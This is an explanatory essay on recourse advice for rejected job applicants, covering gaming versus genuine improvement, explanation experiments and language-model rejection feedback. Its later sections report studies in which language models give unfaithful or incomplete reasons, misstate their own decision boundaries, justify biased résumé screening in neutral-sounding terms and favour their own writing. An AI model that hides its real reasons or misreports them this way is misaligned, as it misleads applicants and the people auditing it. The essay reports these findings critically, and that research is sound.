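Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower whose better-paid job reset her length of employment. This is an example of causal dependence, in which acting on one feature changes others. Someone who earns a master's degree is also older by the end and, if she studied full time, has a gap in her work history. A counterfactual explanation changes only the features it names, so it can describe a profile that the applicant will never have.

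Suppose the model for the analyst post also gives 2 points for a master's degree and deducts 1 point for each year out of work. An applicant with 7 points would have 9 with the degree, all else equal. But after two years of full-time study she has 7 + 2 − 2 = 7, and the model rejects her again. Dependence between features can also help her. If the degree includes SQL, she gains another 3 points and passes with 10, without paying for a separate course.

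In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) calculate such side effects with a matrix that adds up the direct and indirect effects of every action. In one of their tests, simulated loan applicants could not act on their savings directly, but their savings still changed considerably because they had changed other features that affect savings.

Accounting for these side effects makes advice more realistic but doesn't prevent gaming. In the programming test, causal recourse had the correct causal links and still recommended more commits.

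### Which kind of effort pays

An employer can also discourage gaming by changing how it scores applicants. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities and an evaluator who sees only the results. An applicant, for instance, could prepare for an interview by learning things useful in the job or by memorising answers from the internet.

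Their numerical example involves homework and an exam, but it also works for a CV and a skills test. Suppose an hour of padding the CV adds 3 points to the CV score, an hour of memorising answers adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of real learning adds 2 points to each. If the employer counts only the CV, an hour of padding raises the applicant's score more than an hour of learning. If the employer adds the two scores together, an hour of learning adds 4 points to the total and an hour of either shortcut adds 3. Learning remains the best choice as long as neither score has more than twice the weight of the other. But if an hour of learning added only 1 point to each score, one of the shortcuts would raise the total more, whatever the weights.

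Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that never penalises a better result can encourage the kind of effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum can too. A points system like the one in the analyst example can therefore encourage learning, provided the employer measures the right things.

Finding the right things to measure also requires causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it may only produce more contributions if being a good programmer is what leads people to contribute. The company's records may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that can find rules that encourage improvement would also reveal the direction of causation, so an employer can't avoid the causal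 question by choosing a more sophisticated scoring method.

They also show that a feature can encourage improvement without causing ability, if the easiest way to raise the feature's value involves becoming more able. A supervised SQL test could work like this, because the score doesn't make anyone a better analyst but learning SQL may be the easiest way to pass. All this assumes applicants know what the employer counts. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully understand the model or the causal links, which describes most job seekers.

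### Whether advice survives retraining

In the analyst example, the refitted model rejected people because so many had added a word without learning the skill. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. It calls advice performatively valid if a model retrained on people who followed it still accepts the profiles that the original model accepted. In the paper's hiring example, a company advises rejected programmers either to earn a master's degree or to be more active on GitHub. Tools can generate commits automatically, so once many applicants use these tools, commits may stop predicting skill and the retrained model may ignore them.

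They tested the idea on five kinds of simulated data and on a causal model fitted to real data about college grades. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often failed after the model was retrained. With the college data, acceptance among people who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80%. Acceptance under improvement-focused recourse did not fall in any of the tests. The researchers had deliberately made gaming easier than improving, so the 80% drop isn't a forecast for hiring, but it shows how badly such advice can fail.

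Advice to earn a degree can fail too. In another of their examples, people with a degree are qualified if they are in the top 55% for autonomy, and people without one if they are in the top 45%. The company sees degrees and GitHub activity but not autonomy, and it rejects only people who have neither, all of whom are in the bottom 55% for autonomy. If they all earn a degree, only 18% of them become qualified. Once these graduates make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share of all degree holders falls from 55% to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects every one of them. The degree helped some people, but the company had advised a group that was unlikely to benefit enough.

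Employers may retrain their models repeatedly. Avasarala and colleagues simulated this in lending, with people responding to each new model. The model settled within a few rounds on Taiwanese credit card data, but on simulated loan data it never settled when people responded strongly and the lender fully refitted it each time. Advice based on such a model could be out of date before people finished acting on it.

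Two other papers propose ways to make advice last. Ceccon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, designs recommendations to stay valid for a fixed period while other people's responses change the pool of applicants. That would suit a job seeker who needs to know whether a six-month course will still count when she finishes. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) combines recourse with checks for cheating. In its simulations, this combination could lead everyone who needed to improve to do so, but only from certain starting conditions, and the population kept moving through cycles.

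Neither proposal has been tried on job seekers. Advice can fail when places are limited, even if the scoring model never changes. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) found, on income, credit and synthetic data, that aiming for the old threshold hardly raised acceptance when many people did it.

### Applicants who need a job now

Someone whose benefit runs out next month can't spend six months learning SQL. She may reasonably prefer a change that gets her an interview this week, even if it makes her no better at the job. In the programming simulation, improvement took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse. König and colleagues concede that advice that takes less effort has advantages for the applicant, and that gaming may be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose. Miller and colleagues cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who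 argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a decision rule.

König and colleagues reply that advice that doesn't improve the applicant is bad for either the employer or the applicant. If the employer guarantees that it will accept people who follow the advice, it commits to decisions it knows are wrong. If it guarantees nothing, applicants may put in the effort and then be rejected by the next version of the model. Any accurate model, however, should detect real improvement.

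This is a good argument against spending weeks on a GitHub profile that nobody will value next year. It is weaker against editing a CV, which takes minutes and does the applicant little harm if it fails. Some edits are also honest. An applicant who knows PostgreSQL but hasn't written "SQL" on her CV should add the word, because it gives the model more accurate information about her. But if she claims a skill she lacks, she may be found out at the interview or fail in the job, and if many people do the same, the word loses its value for those who have the skill.

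An adviser could therefore suggest honest edits for this week's applications and a course for later ones, and say how long each would take and how likely it is to succeed. König and colleagues want to drop the requirement that recourse satisfy the current model, because that requirement could exclude useful ways to improve. By the same reasoning, an adviser who suggests only ways to improve leaves out honest ways to be accepted sooner.

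Improvement also means getting better at the job the employer wants done. Learning SQL is of little use to someone who would rather leave data analysis. König and colleagues (2025) warn that organisations could use recourse to steer applicants towards the organisation's goals, and that this is ethically troubling when those goals conflict with what the applicants want.

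## The internship experiment: do people plan better with counterfactuals?

A suggestion that works in theory may still lead to a bad plan, because the job seeker has to fit it around rent, family and course dates. None of the studies described so far observed anyone doing this. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people had to turn an explanation into a plan. In the first, participants succeeded about as often with reason codes as with a counterfactual explanation. When the course timetable made the suggested route slow, they found a faster route far more often with reason codes.

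### Seven routes to an internship

Participants played a college career counsellor advising students who had been turned down for an internship. Each student's résumé showed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. The hiring manager explained the refusal with either a counterfactual, which gave one set of star ratings that would have led to an offer, or reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. The participant then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable, and each course added one star to one skill.

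The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible. According to the instructions, the students were the first in their families to attend college, could barely afford their rent, and would have to drop out if they lost their housing. Participants earned a bonus of 5 cents for a plan that succeeded in two semesters, 1 cent for one that took three, and nothing for one that failed.

Upadhyay and colleagues generated synthetic résumés with all 1,296 possible combinations of four ratings and used a logistic regression to accept or reject each one. This model multiplies each rating by a weight (0.8, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2), adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so it works like the points system in the analyst example. For the tasks, they picked rejected résumés that needed at least three more stars and that only seven combinations of courses could get accepted.

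The names of the skills changed from task to task. Suppose they are calculus (0.8), statistics (0.5), algebra (0.3) and geometry (0.2). If a student can take each subject only once a semester, the published figures imply that she needs 2.1 more points, and that these are the seven routes:

| Courses | Points gained | Semesters if calculus starts late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calculus, 1 statistics | 2.1 | 3 |
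| 2 calculus, 2 statistics | 2.6 | 3 |
| 2 calculus, 1 statistics, 1 algebra | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 calculus, 1 statistics, 1 geometry | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2 calculus, 2 algebra | 2.2 | 3 |
| 2 calculus, 1 algebra, 1 geometry | 2.1 | 3 |
| 1 calculus, 2 statistics, 1 algebra | 2.1 | 2 |

The counterfactual described the accepted résumé closest to the student's own, shown here in the first row. With an "aligned" timetable, a student could complete any of the seven routes in two semesters. With a "misaligned" one, the college did not teach the most important skill until the second semester, so only the last route could still be completed in two semesters. The model had no data on the timetable or the student's rent.

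Reason codes would list calculus, statistics and algebra. A participant who notices that calculus starts late can move down the list, take statistics twice and add algebra. With the counterfactual, she knows that two courses in calculus and one in statistics are enough, but not what could replace the second calculus course.

### Most people followed the suggestion

In the first experiment, 118 people finished and 100 passed both attention checks. Each worked with both types of explanation and both types of timetable. The success rates for their plans were 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. The difference was not significant, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected more successful plans with counterfactuals.

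The two explanations differed more in speed. With misaligned timetables, successful plans took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so on average 90% of a participant's successful plans took three semesters with counterfactuals, compared with 47% with reason codes. With aligned timetables, plans made with counterfactuals were slightly but significantly faster, averaging 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

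When asked how they had chosen the courses in their last task, the vast majority of participants with a counterfactual said they had followed it closely. Following it exactly always led to acceptance, so plans in this group failed only when participants departed from it. One participant didn't want a student to wait until the end of the summer and hoped that more geometry would make up for less statistics. Participants had to guess at such swaps because the counterfactual didn't show how many stars in one skill could replace a star in another.

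Some participants treated the size of a suggested change as a sign of how important the skill was, but a counterfactual doesn't show importance. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) found similar behaviour in interviews with nine people about explanations of credit card decisions. When an explanation lacked information the interviewees wanted, they often made assumptions without noticing.

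Participants may also have followed the counterfactual out of caution, since it guaranteed success. But the bonus for a fast plan was five times the bonus for a slow one, so a faster plan was worth trying if it had more than a one-in-five chance of success. The story about the students' housing also gave participants a reason to try a faster plan.

Even so, 74% of participants preferred counterfactuals. They liked the exact numbers and found it easier to choose courses with them. Among the 26% who preferred reason codes, some said the codes left them more choice, and one wrote that the codes felt "more like advice". Another found the counterfactual misleading because it showed only one example of a successful application.

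These results matter for autonomy because most participants took the route they had read about, even when it put the student's housing at risk. They did so although all seven routes remained open, the counterfactual was true, and nobody was trying to manipulate them. An employment service that chose the format its users liked better would have picked the one that led to slower plans.

### A bar chart and a second suggestion

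Upadhyay and colleagues then tested whether other explanations worked better than reason codes. In the second experiment, they compared reason codes with a bar chart whose bar lengths showed each skill's weight in the model. In the third, they compared reason codes with two counterfactuals shown side by side, and added a "semi-aligned" timetable, under which a student could complete one of the two suggestions in two semesters but needed three for the other.

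| | Plans that succeeded | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 | 74% |
| Experiment 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 | 26% |
| Experiment 2: bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 | 76% |
| Experiment 2: reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 | 24% |
| Experiment 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 | 75% |
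| Experiment 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 25% |

The bar chart gave participants more information than the ranking but did not significantly raise the success rate. With misaligned timetables, it led to slower plans, probably because a long bar drew people towards the top skill even when the course came late. One participant took two astronomy courses because astronomy looked almost twice as important as anything else.

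Two counterfactuals did raise the success rate, to 88.1% compared with 72.3% for reason codes, and the advantage held with every timetable. Participants also made faster plans when one of the two suggestions fitted the timetable, because they usually noticed which one did. When neither fitted, plans were about as slow as with a single counterfactual. One participant wrote that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", although a two-semester route existed. A second suggestion therefore helped people choose between the two they saw but seldom led them to look for a third.

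Whether two counterfactuals are better than reason codes depends on how long the student can wait. If the overall success rates also apply to the misaligned tasks, 88 out of 100 students would be accepted with two counterfactuals, but only about 4 of them within two semesters. With reason codes, 72 would be accepted, about 46 of them within two semesters. A student who will lose her room after two semesters is therefore much better off with reason codes, while one who can wait longer because she lives with her parents should prefer two counterfactuals.

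The experiments don't directly show how much the second counterfactual added to the first, because no participant compared one counterfactual with two. The success rate was almost ten points higher than in the first experiment, but the participants and some of the timetables were different.

Diverse suggestions, which the Antwerp team recommended, would therefore help only if one of them suited the applicant. Asking about her limits before the search begins is more reliable, though she gives up some privacy. If the search had excluded plans longer than two semesters, it would have returned the last row of the table of routes. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) cites a study in which people benefited more from setting such limits, for instance by ruling out a change, than from ranking features by priority. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual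 Explanations* (2025), a study of 41 people in credit scenarios, likewise proposes a two-stage model of how people choose, based on whether a change is acceptable and how far it is from their present situation.

A counterfactual could also give a range of acceptable values instead of a single value. In an experiment on house prices, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that only explanations with ranges gave people a significantly better understanding of the model than no explanation. But participants who saw ranges also relied on the AI more often, which would be a disadvantage if job seekers already follow suggestions too closely.

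### Crowdworkers and invented students

Participants in the internship experiments were crowdworkers who earned $4 plus a few cents in bonuses for about 20 minutes' work on the first study. They were advising invented students, so a bad plan had almost no consequences for them. A real applicant has far more reason to look for a faster route, but may also be more afraid to depart from a suggestion she believes will work. The experiments cannot show which tendency is stronger.

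Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that one clear failure is enough to show that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans. That is right, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the misaligned timetables to make the suggested route slow. Nobody has measured how often real suggestions conflict with an applicant's circumstances, though the researchers consider such conflicts likely because no model has data on everything that matters to a person.

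The good results for reason codes may be harder to repeat in practice. The experiment had only four skills, so a list of the top three revealed the order of all four. Such a list could not do this for the thousands of skills in the Flemish data. The experiment's reason codes also named skills that the student should improve, which made them more helpful than those of American lenders.

### What candidates, recruiters and companies want

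The internship participants knew only the job information given in the task. People in recruitment also bring their own knowledge. Three researchers at Maastricht University examined how they use explanations of job recommendations. These explanations gave reasons why a person and a vacancy matched, but no counterfactuals.

For *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev interviewed two candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives for about an hour each. They showed everyone the same kinds of explanation: a text written by ChatGPT, a bar chart, and a graph of the links between a candidate and a vacancy.

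Both candidates preferred the text but wanted it short, with salary, travel distance and minimum requirements at the top, so that they could quickly discard unsuitable jobs. They found the bar chart almost useless because it gave weight to other people and vacancies they did not know. One wanted it to show which of her own skills counted, for example that Excel mattered and truck driving did not. The candidates also wanted to know why the system had not recommended other vacancies that looked closer to their profile. The internship participants seldom asked the similar question of what other routes there were.

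The recruiters also preferred text, partly because it gave them arguments for persuading candidates and companies to accept a match. This weakens the candidate's position, since she may hear the explanation from someone who wants her to say yes. The company representatives preferred the graph, which they could take in at a glance once they had learnt to read it. With two people in each group, these preferences are only a starting point for larger studies.

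### Real explanations against random ones

In *Creating Healthy Friction* (2024), the same team of Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev tested whether explanations help people decide. They gave 30 people, ten from each group, a list of five recommendations and asked them to choose the best match. Candidates chose a vacancy for an invented job seeker whose CV they had read. Everyone did the task twice, once with the model's real explanations and once with explanations in which the researchers had randomly changed how much each factor counted.

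Only 7 of the 30 changed their choice between the two rounds. On a scale from 0 to 3, their choices scored 1.03 on average with the real explanations and 1.33 with the random ones. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.65 with the real explanations and 6.36 with the random ones, and usefulness was rated 7.02 and 6.65. None of these differences was significant for any group.

Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that participants mostly relied on their own judgement. They picked facts out of the explanation, such as a candidate's work experience, and decided for themselves how much each one mattered. Some described work experience as the model's main argument even though it had little weight in the random explanation.

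However, the test was not very sensitive, because participants saw the same five options twice and the texts often differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important". No one did the task without explanations, so the study can't show whether having an explanation changes decisions. The study does show that people may rate an explanation highly without noticing whether it is accurate, so a job seeker's satisfaction with her feedback is poor evidence that the feedback is right.

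The Maastricht participants largely ignored the model's reasoning, whereas most of the internship participants followed the counterfactual, probably because the tasks differed. The Maastricht participants had a CV and a vacancy to judge for themselves, and the explanations did not tell them what to do. The internship participants had little other information, and the counterfactual gave them a complete answer. If so, a newcomer to a field is more likely to follow a skill suggestion closely than someone who has worked in it for ten years and knows what employers there want.

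Recruiters can also like an explanation without understanding the system any better. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three types. Among the managers who saw counterfactuals, the average rating of the dashboard rose from 2.81 to 3.10. But among those who also knew least about AI, the average number of correct answers to five factual questions fell from 2.93 to 2.36. An employer that adds counterfactuals to its software could therefore get good reviews from its staff while some recruiters become less able to explain a rejection to an applicant.

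The Maastricht team recommends that explanations help people decide rather than persuade them that the model is right. For each vacancy, the system would list the main arguments for and against, and the user would weigh them. The "healthy friction" of the title occurs when an explanation conflicts with what someone already thinks and makes her reconsider. In *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), Schellingerhout planned to test such explanations on people using their own CVs, so they would not have to imagine someone else's career. The team's later recommender, presented in *OKRA* (2025), was biased against candidates from rural areas, as were the systems it was compared with. A list of arguments for and against each vacancy would not reveal this bias to a rural job seeker, because she would see only the vacancies the system had chosen for her.

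## Rejection feedback written by language models

For its interviews, the Maastricht team had ChatGPT put a job recommender's reasons into words. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also screen résumés and write the reasons for a rejection. It doesn't need a fixed list of skills. Software that searches for "SQL" as a word may miss an applicant who wrote "PostgreSQL", but a language model will usually recognise that she knows SQL.

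Without a list of skills, however, nobody can search for the smallest change as the Flemish studies did. SEDC could test a job seeker's 4,989 missing skills one by one because each was a column in the data. A résumé in ordinary prose has no columns, and any change in wording might affect the result. It is easy to ask a language model for feedback instead, but its explanation may omit a factor that influenced the decision or cite one that did not. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls the first kind of explanation incomplete and the second unsound.

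### A true reason that doesn't help

A true explanation can still be useless to the person who acts on it if it is incomplete. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in rules for American benefits and for access to computer systems, not in hiring. In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in, either of which bars it from admission. A language model given both the rules and the application explained only that the family's assets were too high. If the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

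A job seeker could have the same experience. Suppose a haulage firm in Flanders requires a lorry licence and a certain level of Dutch, and rejects an applicant who has neither. The feedback mentions only the licence. She spends three months and most of her savings getting one, applies for the firm's next vacancy and is rejected again, this time because of her Dutch.

The first explanation lacked what Arunkumar calls recourse validity, which means that changing what an explanation cites can reverse the decision. Let C be the set of features that the explanation cites. The explanation is recourse-valid if

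h(x′) = 1 for some x′ that differs from x only in features in C

As before, x is the applicant's data and h is the decision. C excludes whatever defines what the person asked for. Advice to apply for a warehouse job instead is therefore not recourse for the driver, although she might welcome it.

Whether one true reason is enough depends on how the reasons overlap. In this theory, a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever else is true of the applicant. An explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. If it cites none from one of the reasons, that reason still guarantees a refusal after the applicant changes the cited facts. If it cites at least one from each, the remaining facts no longer guarantee a refusal, so some change to the cited facts will reverse the decision. The driver's two reasons share no facts,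 so she needs to be told about both.

The analyst example turns out differently because its points system lets one skill make up for another, unlike the haulage firm's strict requirements. All five skills together are worth 12 points. Without Python and SQL, an applicant can score at most 5, so lacking both guarantees a rejection. The same is true of the other two pairs. She therefore has three reasons for her rejection, and any two of them share a skill. Feedback that she lacks Python and SQL gives only one of these reasons, but she can still pass by acting on it.

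### Twenty models and seven sets of rules

Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs that can compute every reason for a refusal. Four sets govern access to computer systems, and three govern food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the sets, at least 95% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that gave recourse. In the seventh, the reasons shared a feature and any one of them was enough for recourse.

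Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals, under various instructions. By default, they were given the rules and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the features that each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing those features could reverse the refusal. A person also labeled the cited features in a sample of 200 explanations, and these labels led to the same verdict 95% of the time.

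Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the default explanations cited a real reason for the refusal. Recourse validity varied far more, from 23% to 99%:

| Models | Recourse-valid explanations of refusals with several reasons |
|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 23% to 70% |
| 4 larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| 5 frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

An employer could thus avoid most of these failures by paying for one of the best commercial models, but not by running a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep applicants' data in-house. Letting a model reason before it answers also helped. It raised the scores of four of the open models from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But even the frontier models averaged only 84% when a rejection had four or more reasons. The applicants furthest from meeting the requirements, who have the most work to do, are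 therefore also the most likely to get advice that fails.

Checking whether feedback is accurate doesn't reveal whether following it would help. Arunkumar had three language models rate explanations from 1 to 5. When the models rated whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5, and the ratings did little better than chance at separating useful explanations from useless ones. When they rated whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of the three ranked a recourse-valid explanation above an invalid one about 97% of the time. An employer that audits its rejection letters should therefore check whether acting on the feedback would work.

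### Asking for every reason

Adding one sentence to the instructions, asking for every rule that caused the refusal, raised recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The small models' answers became longer, and most of these models cited more facts unrelated to the refusal. Arunkumar tried asking three small models what the person should change, but this had almost no effect. Those models did best, averaging 95%, when a program computed the reasons and the model only had to put them into words.

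A full list would help the driver even if she never meets both requirements. If she would need two years to reach the required level of Dutch, she can decide against the licence before paying for it.

The percentages above overstate how often the advice works, because an explanation is recourse-valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also tested the exact changes that 13 of the models proposed when they addressed the person directly. Those changes worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, although 37% to 95% of the same models' explanations were recourse-valid.

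Some people can do nothing to reverse a refusal. In the three benefit systems, facts that the applicant can't change were enough for a refusal in 45% to 86% of the possible cases with several reasons for refusal. Those percentages count every combination of facts equally, so they don't describe real applicants. Arunkumar also did not measure whether the models tell people when no change will help. Employers' feedback should tell applicants this too, for instance when the firm has already filled the post and plans no other.

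Hiring also differs from benefits in that meeting all the requirements is often not enough. Anyone who satisfies the rules for food assistance is eligible for it, but a firm with one vacancy and 40 qualified drivers will reject 39 of them. For those 39, a list of unmet requirements would be empty, so useful feedback would have to compare them with the person hired.

### When the model explains its own decision

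Arunkumar's models explained decisions made by written rules. When a language model does the screening, its own explanation may be the only one available, and such explanations are often wrong. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks unrelated to hiring, such as judging from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. They asked each model what change to the case would have altered its prediction, then gave it the altered case in a new conversation to check whether the prediction changed.

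Without further instructions, the models proposed changes that nearly always worked but were far too large. On average, only about 3% were the smallest possible. To get a house into the expensive class, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed suggestions failed every time, so random variation does not explain the failures.

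For the rejected analyst, an answer of the first kind might list a doctorate, fluent Dutch and ten years' experience. One of the second kind might list only Python, which would leave her one point short. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, and Arunkumar cites later work in which larger models made such mistakes less often.

A model's stated reasons can also hide discrimination. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed little bias in a simple test. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning justified these decisions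 in neutral-sounding terms. A man rejected because of this bias might be told that he lacked leadership experience and spend a year gaining some, even though that was not why he was rejected.

More recent models may be less biased. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias related to names. But the models' decisions often did not match their justifications, and when a model compared two résumés, its choice also depended on which one came first. An applicant rejected because of that order could not fix the problem by changing their skills or résumé, but a model asked for feedback would probably still suggest a change.

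Researchers can test a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate by supplying what the model claimed was missing and asking again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applies this test to small models, using possible answers to quiz questions as the "candidates". In one set of trials, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but two further sets showed no significant effect.

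An employer can run this kind of check on every suggestion before sending it. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) has a language model propose several changes at a time and tests each one on the model that made the decision. The method keeps the changes that reverse the decision and reports the failures to the language model, which then proposes others. On four tabular datasets, none of them described as hiring data, it found more working alternatives than DiCE, though DiCE's suggestions required fewer changes. For a résumé, the employer would add "SQL" to the text and screen it again, preferably several times in case the score varies. A suggestion that passes is at least valid for that model, but passing doesn't show that learning SQL would make the applicant better at the job.

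### Rewording as the cheapest change

A language model that reads whole sentences may respond to how an applicant writes as well as to what she can do. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots became common and had several language models rewrite only the summary at the top of each. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger.

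Most of the models strongly favoured their own summaries. After adjusting for the quality of the writing, Xu and colleagues estimated the major models' bias at 67% to 82%. Bias here is the chance that a model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other, so a model with a bias of 82% would choose its own of two equally good summaries 91 times out of 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

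For such a screener, the smallest change that reverses a rejection may be a new summary, which takes five minutes to write and doesn't change the applicant's skills. This is what the earlier discussion of recourse called acceptance without improvement. Rewriting the summary is more honest than listing a skill one lacks, provided the new summary is accurate. It might also please human readers, since Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which help with writing a résumé increased hiring. But the applicant doesn't know which model the employer uses, and the advantage disappears once all applicants do the same.

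Employers are unlikely to tell an applicant, "Had GPT-4o written your summary, we would have invited you." But where that is true, knowing this would give her strong grounds for contesting the decision and save her from taking a course she doesn't need.

The experiment probably overstates the effect on a complete application, because the models received only the two summaries, without the work history or a vacancy. Employers can also reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a text came from, or combined their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. These measures cut the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%.

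### A recruiter, a mentor and a moderator

Job seekers can get feedback without waiting for an employer to provide it. Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, built a system that lets them upload a résumé and a job advertisement and discuss their chances. They designed it with four job seekers. One had tried ChatGPT and found it "too positive most of the time". Another suspected that some vacancies were meant only for internal candidates.

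The system has three agents, each a language model with its own role. A recruiter agent looks for gaps, and a mentor agent points out strengths and suggests skills to learn, ways to prepare for an interview and improvements to the résumé. A moderator agent settles their disagreements and writes the answer. The job seeker also sees a matching score, the average of the recruiter's and the mentor's scores.

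Twenty other job seekers, from five countries, tried the system during interviews of about 45 minutes. They rated their past experience of recruitment beforehand and the system afterwards, on the same scales. The system scored 34% higher for giving them something to act on, 30% higher for trust and 40% higher for fairness. Sixteen valued learning how their profile matched the job, and one liked being able to tell essential skills from desirable ones. Of the 13 who appreciated having both a recruiter and a mentor, nine found the recruiter's criticism more useful.

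These ratings compare the system with employers who had often given no feedback, so almost any specific answer would have done well. They also don't show that the advice was right. No employer took part, and the system calculated the matching score itself, so a suggestion could raise the score without affecting any hiring decision. Eighteen participants trusted the feedback because it explained how their profile fitted the job, often in a way that matched what they already thought of themselves. The Maastricht experiment with random explanations suggests that such trust is weak evidence of accuracy.

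The fairness ratings have a similar weakness. One participant asked whether a two-year career break after childbirth would change her chances, and people were reassured that the answer wasn't biased. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is a description of its own behaviour, like those that Mayne and colleagues found unreliable. Uploading the same résumé with and without the break would have been a better test.

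One man who wanted a senior post complained that the system suggested a PhD, which he couldn't consider because he had a family to support. Five participants wanted advice that took account of their personal situation. Another participant wanted to know whether she would still have a chance without a skill she couldn't realistically acquire. A counterfactual search could test this by excluding that skill and looking for another route. The system also sometimes lost details from a résumé or job description during long conversations, so it could have recommended a skill that the person had already listed.

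Bhattacharya and Verbert see little risk that people will rely on the system too much, since most participants were sceptical and said they would check its advice. The internship experiment gives reason for caution, because it recorded what people did with a suggestion, and most followed it. Nobody has reported whether the 20 job seekers acted on the suggestions they received or found work.

### Asking a chatbot after a rejection

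Many people already ask ordinary chatbots about job rejections and careers. *Rejected for a job?* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which one in three candidates told an AI about a rejection before telling their partner. Some asked whether the rejection was their fault. Fortune (2025) cites a study from Southeastern Oklahoma State University in which about a quarter of Generation Z had followed ChatGPT's career advice, and only 3% of that group regretted it. But *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (Kogod School of Business, 2026) reports that only 33% of American students graduating in 2025 had used AI in their job search, mostly to write cover letters and résumés or to prepare for interviews.

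In a survey from early 2026, ZipRecruiter's *AI-Powered Job Seekers Are Twice as Likely to Land an Offer* found that 92% of job seekers with a graduate degree used AI in their search, compared with 60% of those who had only finished high school. This difference could explain part of the higher offer rate in the title, since people with more education may get more offers whether or not they use AI.

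A chatbot outside the employer's system has no access to the screening rules or the other applications. Arunkumar tested something similar by withholding the rules from the strongest open model. Its recourse validity fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the public housing cases. If a job seeker asks a chatbot whether the rejection was her fault, it can only guess. It can point out gaps in the résumé she pasted in, but it can't check whether the firm promoted an internal candidate. The conversation may therefore leave her feeling more responsible for the rejection than she was.

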